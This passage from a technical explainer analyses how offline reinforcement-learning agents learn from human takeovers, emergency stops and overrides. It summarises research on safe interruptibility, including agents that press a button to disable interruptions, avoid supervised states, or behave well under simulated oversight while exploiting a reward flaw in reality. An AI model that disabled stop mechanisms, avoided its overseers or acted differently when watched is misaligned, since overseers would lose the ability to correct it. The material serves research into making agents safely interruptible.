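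If the supervised route has the 400 trips and the unsupervised one has the 25, the scores become 9 and 4, so pessimism widens the supervised route's lead beyond the gap in true values. This is realistic, because companies often collect their early data with a safety driver or operator present. A log from such a period may contain only supervised driving, and a pessimistic agent trained on it would have little reason to choose an unsupervised route.

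### Recording the takeover and what follows

Recording a human takeover through to its outcome adds data about the difficult situation and links that situation to a success. In Sirius, the human and the robot together completed every task, so every run in the deployment data ends in success.

The estimated value of a difficult state may then be too high for a robot working alone. If the delivery robot would fail at half of its crossings without help, but the operator rescues it each time, the junction's value estimated from the log is 9, while its value without an operator would be 4.5. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns that takeovers can hide a policy's failures unless the record separates human control from autonomous control. It recommends recording what triggered each takeover, how it ended, which actions the robot proposed and which it executed.

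Liu and colleagues found it hard to learn useful values from the Sirius data with implicit Q-learning. They tried a reward of 0.25 in states where the human was in control and −0.25 in the states just before a takeover. This worked better than rewarding only success, but worse than their own method. The designers chose the −0.25 penalty, so any avoidance it caused would not count as unintended.

Sirius also ignores the 15 robot actions (about two seconds) before each takeover, because they probably include the mistake. This makes sense for a robot that imitates its data. For a pessimistic agent, though, deleting those actions could leave a log that shows the human's correction without the steps that led to it. Those steps would then look unfamiliar to the agent, even though the robot had taken them many times. This is an inference from how the penalties work, which Liu and colleagues did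 not test.

Takeovers also don't always start at a clear moment. Wang and Zhou found that drivers had started to act before the system disengaged in 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering. A log that marks the takeover at disengagement therefore records some of the driver's actions as the system's.

### Ending the record at the stop

Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 cases in which a car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when its assistance system disengaged. In 78.5% of them, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. A log that ended when the person stepped in would therefore leave out the recovery and, in most of these cases, the moment closest to a collision.

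The learner still needs a value for whatever would have come next. *Gymnasium* (2024), a standard interface for reinforcement-learning environments, distinguishes two kinds of ending. Termination means the task is over and no further reward is available. Truncation means the task could have continued but the episode was cut short, usually by a time limit. *rl-triton* (2026), a software library for training agents, follows the same convention. It sets the value after a termination to zero and, after a truncation, uses an estimate of the value of what would have followed.

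An emergency stop is like a termination because it depends on what the robot did, but it is also like a truncation because the delivery could have continued.

In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) trained a real car on a 250-metre stretch of road, rewarding it for forward speed and ending each episode when the safety driver took control. A "done" flag set all later value to zero, so the value of a state was roughly the distance the car could cover before a takeover. They acknowledge that such an agent may avoid harder manoeuvres, such as turning right in the UK. Their algorithm was not a pessimistic offline method, so ending the episode at a takeover can encourage avoidance even without pessimistic value estimation.

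Whether a human intervention lowers or raises the agent's total reward depends on the sign of the reward. Suppose an episode lasts 10 steps, a person stops it after step 4, and later rewards count in full.

- With a reward of 1 per step, a stop coded as final is worth 4, while an uninterrupted run is worth 10. The agent avoids the stop.
- With a cost of 1 per step, which designers might use to encourage speed, the stop is worth −4 and the full run −10. The agent seeks the stop.
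- With the same cost, if the learner instead values each of the six missing steps at a floor of −2, the stop is worth −4 − 12 = −16. The agent avoids it again.

The agent would be indifferent to being stopped if the learner valued each missing step at −1, the reward the agent would actually have received. Any lower estimate makes the agent avoid being stopped, and any higher one makes it prefer being stopped.

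Researchers have known about the problem with final states for years. *DERAIL* (2020) tests for it with two tasks in which an agent can end the episode early or continue until time runs out. Every reward is +1 in one task and −1 in the other, so an algorithm biased towards ending early does well only in the −1 task. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) traces the biases towards ending early and towards continuing to the same hidden assumption, that the final state is worth zero.

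*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) calls it a common mistake to treat a time limit as a real ending, and recommends using the estimated value of the last state instead. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) suggests learning an explicit reward for the state that follows the end of an episode. These remedies can work well for ordinary time limits, because other episodes usually show what happens next. But if people always stop the robot in a certain state, the log contains no later steps from that state, and a pessimistic method is likely to give it a very low value. Coding the stop as a truncation then removes the avoidance caused by treating it as a real ending, but introduces avoidance caused by the pessimistic estimate.

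The floor of −2 resembles settings used in practice. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) ran two pessimistic algorithms, ATAC and PSPI, with a lower limit on the values used in training. When no reward is below −1, that limit equals the value of receiving −2 at every step forever. In a small grid world, they also used an algorithm that starts from pessimistic values and treats any run shorter than the full episode as having the lowest return. All the runs that touched lava were short, so avoiding short runs was desirable there. The same rule would also assign the lowest return to a run that a cautious operator had stopped for no good reason.

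A final flag can have the opposite effect on pessimism, because it adds an ending to the data. Li and colleagues point out that a simulated robot can then stay in familiar states by falling over, since many logged episodes end in a fall. To prevent this, they removed the final steps from the data in their wrong-reward experiments. When they did the same with the correct reward, ATAC and PSPI performed about as before, but CQL's score on one walking-robot dataset dropped from 109 to about zero. They suspect that training became unstable. A change in performance after recoding therefore doesn't necessarily reflect a change in what the agent avoids.

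### Discarding the episode

Some teams delete interrupted episodes. Kendall and colleagues used an "undo" function when an episode ended for a reason other than bad driving, such as another driver wanting to use the road. It removed the episode and restored the model to its earlier state, so that a harmless interruption wouldn't lower the value the model assigned to the road.

Deleting failed runs is riskier. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes a project that penalised a simulated car 0.1 per step and stopped each run after 1,200 steps. When the project updated its value estimates, it left out the whole of any run that reached this limit. Such a run would have received about 120 in time penalties alone, so leaving it out made the estimates what the paper calls "somewhat optimistic". Knox and colleagues say they rarely had information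 about whether driving projects code a time limit as a terminal state.

Whether missing data bias value estimates depends on why the data are missing. *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proved that when records break off and never resume, standard value estimates remain unbiased if the recorded information fully explains the gaps, but can be biased if the gaps depend on unrecorded outcomes. The log may contain enough to account for a stop if the operator reacted to a cyclist visible on the robot's camera, but may not if the operator reacted to something outside the camera's view. The data alone cannot show which case applies. *Q-OIL* found that people tend to intervene when a robot's progress stalls, which a log of the preceding steps should at least show.

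Wei, Qu and Miao (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, likewise find that estimates are biased when rewards are missing for reasons related to their size, even if the states and actions are known. When outcomes are measured as durations, even random gaps cause bias. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Survival Outcomes Under Censoring* (2026) explains that simple estimates are systematically too low because a record that breaks off early looks like a short duration. The run worth 10 that appears to be worth 4 is underestimated in the same way.

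### One set of crossings, recorded in different ways

The delivery robot shows how much these choices can matter. Suppose its log has 400 attempted crossings, and the operator intervenes at the junction in half of them. The robot gets 10 for a delivery and loses 15/√n per step to pessimism, and the detour scores 5.2. Assume also that a delivery takes the same time whether or not the operator takes over.

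| How the company records the 200 interventions | Score for crossing | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover logged through to the delivery | 6.6 | Cross |
| Stop coded as final | 2.6 | Detour |
| Stop coded as truncated, with the rest valued at a floor of 0 | 2.6 | Detour |
| Stop coded as truncated, with the rest valued like a completed crossing | 6.6 | Cross |
| Interrupted crossings discarded | 6.0 | Cross |

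If the company coded the stop as final, the robot would take the detour even without pessimism, because crossing would be worth about 4.1 and the detour 5.9. Pessimism causes the detour when the company codes the stop as truncated and the missing part gets a floor value. Recording the whole takeover prevents the detour here because the junction is well covered and every crossing succeeds. Discarding the interrupted crossings also keeps the robot using the junction, but it does so by removing half of the difficult cases from the data. With fewer than the 106 crossings calculated earlier, the robot would take the detour.

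A different reward can reverse the effect. If the company gave the robot a reward of −1 per step instead of rewarding deliveries, a completed crossing would total −2.7 after discounting. A crossing that the operator stopped on the second step would total −1.9 if the stop were coded as final. Before any pessimistic penalty, the robot would therefore score higher by being stopped than by reaching the customer.

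## Does pessimism change how an agent learns from being overridden?

When a supervisor replaces an agent's action, the log can record either the intended action or the executed one. Researchers have proved that some learning algorithms end up indifferent to overrides, so they have no incentive to avoid the supervisor. The proofs assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every state forever. An agent that learns from a fixed log can't do that, and pessimism then affects which way it errs.

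### Treating an override as outside the task

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, so the robot has a reason to stay indoors, although its designers consider the outside work more important.

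Their remedy is to treat the interruption as a temporary change to the robot's policy, and not as something that the environment does to it. If $I(s)$ is the probability that state $s$ calls for an interruption, and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ is the policy that then takes over, the machine acts according to

$$\theta_t I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a\mid s)+\big(1-\theta_t I(s)\big)\,\pi(a\mid s).$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the probability that the machine obeys when someone presses the button. Orseau and Armstrong call a policy safely interruptible if, as $\theta_t$ rises to 1, it still comes to choose the actions that would be best if nobody ever interrupted again. A safely interruptible warehouse robot would keep going outside, and the person would keep fetching it when it rained.

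### Which learning rules take overrides into account

Langlois and Everitt generalised this idea in the modified-action Markov decision process. They add one function to the standard model, $P_A(a\mid\pi,s)$, which gives the probability that the machine executes action $a$ in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. The function takes the whole policy as input, so it can describe a supervisor who blocks an agent in one state because of how the agent would behave in another.

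They compare four methods. Three of them move $Q(s,a)$, where $a$ is the executed action, towards a target:

- Q-learning uses $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$, the highest estimate in the next state.
- Virtual Sarsa uses $r+\gamma Q(s',a')$, where $a'$ is an action drawn from the agent's own policy, even if the supervisor then replaces it.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the same formula, but $a'$ is the action that the machine actually executes next.
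- Direct reward maximisation has no such target. It tries out whole policies, with the overrides in force, and keeps those that collect the most reward.

In the warehouse, the robot earns 1 whenever it actually carries a box, and being shut down is a separate action with its own value. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa therefore assign a value of 1 to being outside, however often it rains. Empirical Sarsa averages over the actions the robot actually executes outside and gets 0.5, so a robot using it has a reason to stay indoors. But empirical Sarsa does not account for the chance that the supervisor will replace the action the robot is choosing now. Direct reward maximisation also accounts for this chance, so it can also favour policies that avoid triggering the supervisor.

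Orseau and Armstrong had already proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that ordinary Sarsa is not, and they proposed the fix that Langlois and Everitt call virtual Sarsa. An agent that ignores overrides will often collect less reward than it could. *Discovering Agents* (2022), which redraws the model as a causal graph, notes that ignoring how overrides work is in general suboptimal for the agent.

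### What the agents did in experiments

Langlois and Everitt tested the four methods in a small environment called Simulation-Oversight. The agent first chooses between doing a task in reality (Real) and in a simulation (Sim), but 10% of the time it randomly ends up in the other one. It can then Complete the task honestly, for a reward of 2 in Real or 0 in Sim, or Exploit a flaw in the reward function, for 3 in Real or 1 in Sim. It can also Abort, for −3 in either setting. When the agent enters Real, a supervisor simulates what its policy would do in Sim. If the simulated action is Exploit, the supervisor forces the agent to Abort.

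Each method produced the same policy in all 100 training runs. The average rewards below follow from the environment's rules, including the slips.

| Method | First choice | In Real | In Sim | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Real | Tries to Exploit, forced to Abort | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Sim | Tries to Exploit, forced to Abort | Exploit | 0.6 |
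| Direct reward maximisation | Real | Exploit | Complete | 2.7 |

An agent that always chose Real and Complete would average 1.8. Empirical Sarsa shows state avoidance, giving up the real task because the supervisor is there. Direct reward maximisation produces interference, because its policy behaves well in the simulation but in reality exploits the flaw in the reward function. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low reward, because they make this flaw obvious to the supervisor.

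In the off-switch gridworld from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a robot has to pass through a corridor cell where, half the time, its supervisor interrupts it and holds it in place until the episode ends. It can take a longer route over a button that turns the interruptions off. The reward is 50 for reaching the goal and −1 for each step, so the robot earns more on average by pressing the button. In Langlois and Everitt's version, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa did not press the button, while empirical Sarsa and direct reward maximisation did. Their plots cover 15 runs per method, though their appendix gives 10. The result for virtual Sarsa is less secure than the others because individual runs switched between the two strategies during training.

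The original experiments in *AI Safety Gridworlds* used neural networks. A2C, which learns from the actions of its current policy, learned to press the button. Rainbow, which is based on Q-learning, did not, but its result depended on a small change to its code. The change made Rainbow update the value of the action executed during an interruption rather than the one the agent had proposed.

Indifference to being overridden is harmful in a companion environment, where the agent can drink whisky on its way to some gold. Once it drinks, random actions replace 90% of its choices. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank the whisky because they value the next state as if they could still act freely there. The two methods that avoided the whisky were the same two that disabled the off switch.

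### The condition behind indifference

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to the values of the problem without overrides if every state-action pair occurs infinitely often. An action counts only if it is executed, so repeatedly attempting one that the supervisor always blocks is not enough. They point out that the usual way of exploring, taking occasional random actions, does not guarantee that this condition is met.

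In Simulation-Oversight, the condition held because of exploration noise. The agents acted at random 10% of the time, so the simulated action was not Exploit in about 7% of the supervisor's checks. By the rules of the environment, about 6% of visits to Real therefore ended with the agent executing Exploit and earning 3. Without those random actions, Q-learning would have had no evidence that exploiting the flaw in Real earned any reward.

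Orseau and Armstrong deliberately let some interruptions fail, because always interrupting can prevent convergence. Under one of their schedules, with the constants set to 1, the stop button fails with probability $1/\sqrt n$ on the $n$th visit to a state, and the agent explores with the same probability. If there are three actions and the supervisor always tries to block one that the agent doesn't rank first, the agent executes that action with probability $1/(3n)$. These probabilities sum to infinity, as the proof requires, but the sum grows slowly. The expected number of executions is about 3 after 10,000 visits and about 5 after a million, so a large log could easily contain too few examples to learn from. The schedule also requires a stop button that still fails 1% of the time on the 10,000th visit, which few operators of a delivery robot would accept.

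El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended the theory of safe interruptibility to several agents that learn at once. Their definition still requires infinite exploration, and it also requires that the update for a given state and action not depend on how often interruptions happen. Q-learning meets the second requirement if each agent sees what all the others did. If each agent sees only its own actions, another agent's interruption looks like randomness in the environment, and the agent learns from it.

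*Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (2023) studies how a supervisor could disable some actions without changing which policy is optimal. That would avoid the problem wherever the agent doesn't need the blocked action.

### What happens when the log is finite

The effect of a finite log can be derived from the update rules, but no published experiment appears to have tested it. In a simplified version of Simulation-Oversight, the supervisor replaces every attempt to Exploit in Real with Abort, whatever the agent would do in Sim. This version has no random slips or discounting, and the log records executed actions. Exploit therefore never appears in the log for Real, however many times the agent tried it.

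An in-support update, which implicit Q-learning (IQL) approximates, values a state by the best action that the log contains there:

$$V(s)=\max_{a\in A_{\mathcal D}(s)}Q(s,a),$$

where $A_{\mathcal D}(s)$ is the set of executed actions logged in state $s$.

Suppose first that some logged visits to Real ended in Complete. The agent then values Real at 2, the larger of 2 and −3, and unsupervised Sim at 1, so it chooses Real and completes the task. The indifferent Q-learner does worse because it values Real at 3, tries to Exploit and ends up with −3. In this case, restricting the agent to logged actions makes it both more useful and better behaved.

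Now suppose every logged visit to Real was an attempt to Exploit. Abort is then the only action executed there, so the update values Real at −3 and the agent chooses Sim. Like empirical Sarsa, the update bases the state's value on the override, which produces state avoidance.

This case also meets the stricter test for avoidance, which is that the policy depends on what the overseer does. The supervisor's interventions kept Exploit out of the log. Without them, the same attempts would have put Exploit in the log with a reward of 3, and the agent would have chosen Real.

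A finite log breaks the guarantee even without pessimism, because ordinary offline Q-learning has to extrapolate what Exploit would earn in Real. A neural network might carry over the pattern from Sim, where Exploit earns 1 more than Complete, and produce an estimate of 3. The agent would then behave like an indifferent one, but only by luck. Pessimism rules out estimates that high, as do updates that use only logged actions, so the remaining error can only lower the estimated value of the supervised state.

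### When good behaviour is in the log but rare

Having Complete in the log may not be enough. Suppose that 18 of 20 logged visits to Real ended in Abort and 2 in Complete. An exact maximum still gives a value of 2, but practical methods soften the maximum or add penalties, so their estimate may be lower.

IQL with τ at 0.9 values Real at −0.5, so its estimates favour Sim. They would favour Real only if τ exceeded about 0.97. CQL's penalty treats the supervisor's aborts as logged actions. A policy that always chooses Complete gets $\chi^2=1/0.1-1=9$, so its estimated value in Real is $2-9\alpha$. If every logged visit to Sim ended in Exploit, Sim keeps its value of 1, which is higher once α exceeds 1/9. If the supervisor had aborted only half of the visits to Real, α would have to exceed 1. The more often the supervisor steps in, the more CQL penalises Complete, the action that would have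 made the intervention unnecessary.

Learning from several recorded steps at once should have a similar effect. *AI Safety Gridworlds* limited Rainbow to one-step targets because, with three steps, Rainbow quickly learned to avoid the whisky. A longer recorded sequence includes the consequences of actions the agent didn't choose, and Conservative Peng's Q(λ) would include them too. With λ at 0.5 and the same 20 visits, the target for entering Real is half of the best logged value (2) plus half of the average recorded outcome (−2.5). The total is −0.25 before any penalty, so the agent would choose Sim.

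The supervisor can prevent all of this by replacing Exploit with Complete instead of Abort. Every logged visit then ends with a reward of 2, and the agent chooses Real. An in-support agent avoids a supervised state only if the best action logged there, including the supervisor's own, is worth less than the alternative. It therefore seeks out successful takeovers and avoids being stopped when that loses it reward. Designers can also make pessimism lead towards supervision. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that hands control to a mentor when its predicted value drops.

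### Logging the intended action instead

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes several ways for an agent to learn from a shield, a program that replaces unsafe actions. The agent can assign the reward to the executed action. It can also assign a punishment to the blocked action, or give the blocked action the reward that followed its replacement. An agent that learns from a log of its intended actions does the last of these.

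Langlois and Everitt explain that an agent that observes the action it chose, before an override changes it, treats the override as part of the environment, so even Q-learning takes the override into account. This holds only if the override depends on the action the agent chose in that state, and not on its whole policy.

In the simplified example, the choice of label matters when the supervisor blocks some attempts but not all. If half of the attempts to Exploit go through, a log of intended actions gives Exploit an average of (3 − 3)/2 = 0, while a log of executed actions records Exploit at 3 and Abort at −3.

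| Attempts to Exploit that the supervisor blocks | Is Complete logged in Real? | Agent trained on executed actions | Agent trained on intended actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | No | Real, tries to Exploit | Sim |
| Half | Yes | Real, tries to Exploit | Real, Complete |
| All | No | Sim | Sim |
| All | Yes | Real, Complete | Real, Complete |

Labeling the logged steps with executed actions preserves the agent's indifference as long as a few attempts get through. Labeling them with intended actions removes that indifference. The agent then completes the task honestly if the log contains an example of that, and otherwise avoids the supervised state. When the supervisor blocks every attempt, the label doesn't affect what the agent chooses.

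Labelling by intention has a different drawback when the supervisor completes the task. If Complete replaces every Exploit, the log records a reward of 2 for Exploit, so the agent can learn to rely on the supervisor to correct it. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a related problem in agents that trained behind a shield without feedback about the actions it blocked. These agents failed to learn the safety constraints, and once the researchers removed the shield, they committed more safety violations than agents that had trained without one.

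Many designers therefore deliberately give up indifference. One of the shields in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* gives a reward of −100 for each blocked action, and this feedback improved learning. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) also found that a penalty for triggering the safety check improved training on a simulated pendulum and quadrotor. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) penalises the agent for actions that lead to an intervention, so that it can later work without the supervisor. But an agent could also reduce such penalties by avoiding states where interventions occur.

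If engineers record both actions, they can choose between the labels later, but they still don't know what the blocked action would have led to. Deleting the interrupted steps doesn't provide that information either. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that deletion is harmless in their model, where an interruption depends only on the situation before the action. If engineers delete steps because of where they led, the agent can conclude that a state is unreachable. *AI Safety Gridworlds* mentions a proposal to continue the interrupted episode in simulation, which could supply the missing outcome if the simulator is accurate.

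### Changes in behaviour without learning

An override can also change what an agent does next without changing its value estimates. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) extended the modified-action model to simulated drones that see only part of their surroundings and rely on a learned memory, in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*. While a supervisor flies the drone, that memory keeps updating on manoeuvres that the policy didn't choose. After the supervisor handed control back, the drones were more likely to collide with other aircraft. Three designs gave the memory information about the interruption, and the best of them reduced these collisions by 74% compared with a standard memory. If a delivery robot acts strangely after a takeover, its operators would need to check whether it has learned to avoid them or has only lost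 track of the traffic.

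## What happens when pessimistic agents are trained on wrong rewards?

If pessimism keeps an agent close to the behaviour in its log, this should be easiest to see when the reward is useless, because any good behaviour must then come from something other than the reward. In 2023, Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents, many of them on rewards that were zero, random or the exact opposite of the true ones. Many of these agents still did well at the real task, sometimes better than agents trained on the true reward.

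The proposed explanation is that pessimism gives agents a survival instinct, a tendency to stay within the logged data over the long run, and that the logged data often contain mostly sensible behaviour. Human interventions are one reason logged behaviour is mostly sensible, so the result matters for oversight even though the experiments involved no overseer.

### The lava grid

The smallest experiment uses a grid of 25 squares. The agent can move forward, turn left or turn right, and it has 20 steps to reach a key while avoiding lava. The true reward is +1 for first reaching the key, −1 for touching lava and −0.01 for other steps. The log's 500 episodes are 100 copies of the best route and 400 copies of a run that touches lava. The lava runs end when the agent touches lava, while the successful runs last all 20 steps, with the agent staying on the key once it gets there.

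Li and colleagues compared imitation, which copies the most common logged action in each state, with pessimistic value iteration. The imitator walked into the lava and averaged a return of −1.19. The pessimistic agent reached the key and averaged 0.92, the best possible, whether it learned from true, zero, random or negated rewards.

This happens because the algorithm gives a very low value to any state that no logged run continues from. Suppose the agent touches the lava at the sixth step and the count penalty is 1/√n. With zero rewards, the algorithm's formula values the lava state at −16, while the successful route loses at most 0.1 per step, or 2 in total. Negating the rewards adds 1 for touching lava and subtracts 1 for reaching the key, but the lava route still scores much lower, at about −16 compared with about −3 for the successful route.

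The method works only because the bad runs are short. Li and colleagues call this pattern length bias, meaning that longer runs in a log tend to be better.

### Staying in the data as a hidden constraint

Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem, although nobody wrote the constraint into it. Let $\tilde r$ be the reward in the log, which may be wrong, $\mu(s,a)$ the log's distribution over state-action pairs, and $d_0$ the distribution of starting states. The problem is

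$$\max_\pi V^\pi_{\tilde r}(d_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V^\pi_{c}(d_0)\le 0,\qquad c(s,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if }\mu(s,a)=0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The cost $c$ charges 1 for every step outside the log's support, so the constraint forbids all such steps.

In a 20-step task with rewards between −1 and 1, the total rewards of two policies can differ by at most 40. If the pessimistic penalty for a single unlogged step is larger than that, no difference in reward can offset it. The agent then uses the reward only to choose among policies that take only logged steps.

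The constraint also applies to later steps. An agent that copies a logged action stays within the log at that step, but it may then reach a point where every logged run ended early. Li and colleagues name early stopping and safety interventions as reasons for this. A pessimistic agent plans ahead and avoids actions that lead to such points. A pessimistic delivery robot, for example, would avoid a junction where every logged crossing ended in an emergency stop.

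### When staying in the data is enough

Staying in the log produces good behaviour only if the log has positive data bias, which means that policies that stay in it also do well under the true reward $r$. Formally, $\mu$ is $1/\epsilon$-positively biased for a set $\tilde{\mathcal R}$ of possible rewards if

$$\max_{\tilde r\in\tilde{\mathcal R}}\;\max_{\pi\in\Pi_{\tilde r}(\delta)}\big[V_r^{\pi^*}(d_0)-V_r^{\pi}(d_0)\big]\le \epsilon+O(\delta)\qquad\text{for all }\delta\ge 0.$$

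Here $\pi^*$ is the best policy under the true reward, and $\Pi_{\tilde r}(\delta)$ contains the policies that solve the constrained problem to within $\delta$. The bias is stronger when $\epsilon$ is smaller.

A log made entirely by an optimal policy has unlimited positive bias, because an agent can stay within the logged data only by doing what that policy did. Length bias can also make a log positively biased. In a task with a fixed time limit, this happens if every logged run that lasts to the end earns close to the best possible return.

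The delivery robot's log would have a much weaker bias if it contained both completed crossings and completed detours, because an agent trained on zero rewards could then stay within the logged data on either route. Crossing is worth 8.1 and the detour 5.9, so $\epsilon$ would be at least 2.2.

The main theorem says that, with high probability, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$V_r^{\hat\pi}(d_0)\ge V_r^{\pi^*}(d_0)-\epsilon-O(\iota),$$

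$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Pr(\hat\pi\text{ has left the logged states by step }t)\le \iota,$$

where $\iota=\delta+\kappa(\delta)+o(1)$. Stronger pessimism allows a smaller $\delta$. The term $\kappa(\delta)$ is the most extra logged reward that an agent could gain by relaxing the constraint by $\delta$, and $o(1)$ vanishes as the log grows.

The theorem needs several assumptions:

- All rewards are bounded, and the log is positively biased for every wrong reward under consideration.
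- The log covers everything the best policy does, and everything the best constrained policy does, with a finite coverage ratio.
- $\kappa(\delta)$ is bounded and shrinks to zero with $\delta$. This always holds in tasks with a fixed time limit.
- The algorithm is pessimistic enough. It must compete with every well-covered policy under all rewards that agree with the log's but may be very low outside it.

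Li and colleagues show that several algorithms can meet the last condition when states and actions are finite. These include ATAC and PSPI, the pessimistic algorithms they use most, but not Conservative Q-learning (CQL) or implicit Q-learning (IQL). The analysis also ignores the difficulty of finding a policy that stays within the logged data.

Like the earlier guarantee for pessimistic methods, the theorem depends on good coverage, and it guarantees nothing if the best policy crosses a junction that nobody in the log crossed.

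### How the agents scored

The large experiments compared five algorithms: ATAC, PSPI, IQL, CQL and the decision transformer. In ATAC and PSPI, one network finds unfavourable value estimates that still roughly fit the logged data, and another improves the policy under those estimates. The decision transformer predicts actions from recent history and a target return, and has no pessimism setting.

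Each algorithm learned from the true reward and from three wrong ones: zero everywhere, a random number between 0 and 1 at each step, and the true reward with its sign reversed. The tasks included 15 D4RL datasets for three simulated robots. The hopper has one leg and the walker has two, and for both, an episode ends if the robot falls. The half-cheetah runs on two legs, and its episodes always last 1,000 steps.

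The table gives ATAC's average scores over ten training runs, on a scale where 0 is a random policy's score and 100 is an expert's. "Medium" logs come from a moderately good policy, and "medium-replay" logs combine data from many policies.

| Dataset | Average of the log | Imitation | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
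| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker, medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 14.8 | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
| Half-cheetah, medium | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

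The effect is clearest in the hopper's medium log, where runs last 457 steps on average and their scores rise almost in proportion to their length. ATAC agents trained on wrong rewards stayed upright for at least 997 of 1,000 steps on average, compared with 808 for those trained on the true reward. Imitation can't explain this, because agents trained to imitate the log lasted only 541 steps.

Li and colleagues found similar results on 15 robot-arm tasks from Meta-World. Each log had 10 runs from a scripted policy and 100 from the same policy with added noise. On a peg-insertion task, ATAC succeeded in 82% of trials with the true reward, 88% with zero rewards and 92% with negated ones, compared with 58% for imitation. On a drawer-opening task, though, ATAC with zero rewards succeeded in only 35% of trials, compared with 88% for imitation.

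The researchers created the length bias in these robot-arm logs themselves. In the original Meta-World, every run lasts 500 steps, whether or not it succeeds. The researchers ended successful runs at the goal and marked the goal as final, so that the learner treats a success as lasting forever and a failure as running out of time.

The researchers tried up to four settings for each combination of algorithm, dataset and reward, and on D4RL they kept the one that scored best on the real task. They therefore used the true reward for tuning, even though the agents never saw it. A company with no reliable measure of success could not choose settings this way and might get worse results.

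The chosen settings fit the explanation. ATAC's best setting was more pessimistic under negated rewards than under true rewards on 10 of the 15 D4RL datasets, and equally pessimistic on the other five. This comparison is only suggestive, because the tuning used two training runs per setting and did not isolate the effect of pessimism.

### Where wrong rewards failed

The half-cheetah can't fall, so its logs have no length bias. On its medium log, agents with wrong rewards did about as well as imitators. The medium-expert log contains many ways to run for the full 1,000 steps, some good and some bad, and there ATAC's score fell from 91.5 with the true reward to between 41 and 46 with wrong ones. ATAC scored at least 92 with every reward on the expert log, because all the behaviour it could copy there was good.

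Diverse data weakened the effect for the other robots too. On both medium-replay logs, ATAC did much better than imitation with every reward, but its score fell by 18 to 53 points when the reward was wrong. A diverse log contains more ways to survive, and the agent needs a correct reward to choose among them. Li and colleagues conclude that collecting more diverse data can even hurt if good rewards are unavailable.

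On the walker, CQL trained with zero rewards scored 2.0, 0.5 and 0.8 on the medium, medium-replay and medium-expert logs, compared with 81.4, 74.1 and 109.3 with the true reward. A different network design did not help.

But the wrong rewards may not have been the main cause, because the researchers had also removed from those logs the steps in which a robot falls. When they removed the same steps but kept the true reward, CQL still failed, scoring 2.1, 0.4 and −0.2.

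By the same check, much of ATAC's apparent advantage from wrong rewards on the hopper's random log came from deleting the falls. ATAC scored 5.6 with the true reward and 18 to 31 with wrong ones, but it scored 18.8 with the true reward once the falls were removed. The hopper's medium log is stronger evidence, because removing the falls there raised the true-reward score only from 84.8 to 88.1.

### Is offline learning safe if its data are safe?

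Li and colleagues also derive that if the log covers only safe states, and some safe policy can stay within those states, then a sufficiently pessimistic agent will very probably visit only safe states. The people or programs that collected the data don't need to have behaved safely, because engineers can delete the unsafe parts afterwards.

They tested this on 16 datasets from SafetyGymnasium, a benchmark in which simulated robots incur costs for unsafe behaviour. They deleted every step with a cost and trained ATAC and PSPI on the rest, with the correct reward. Under the benchmark, an agent is safe if its normalised cost is at most 1. By the published averages, ATAC met this limit on 9 of the 16 datasets and PSPI on 6. The best specialised safe-learning method for each dataset met it on 7.

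This simple filter matched specialised methods, which is a good result but well short of reliable safety. On the four tasks that involve moving in a circle, the costs of ATAC and PSPI were between 2.4 and 6 times the limit. Li and colleagues suggest that it is hard to learn safe behaviour from these datasets, since other methods struggled with them too. Deleting steps can also leave gaps that no policy can cross without taking steps that aren't in the log, and then the claim's condition fails. The researchers call the results preliminary. They used three training runs per setting and chose the settings based on the costs.

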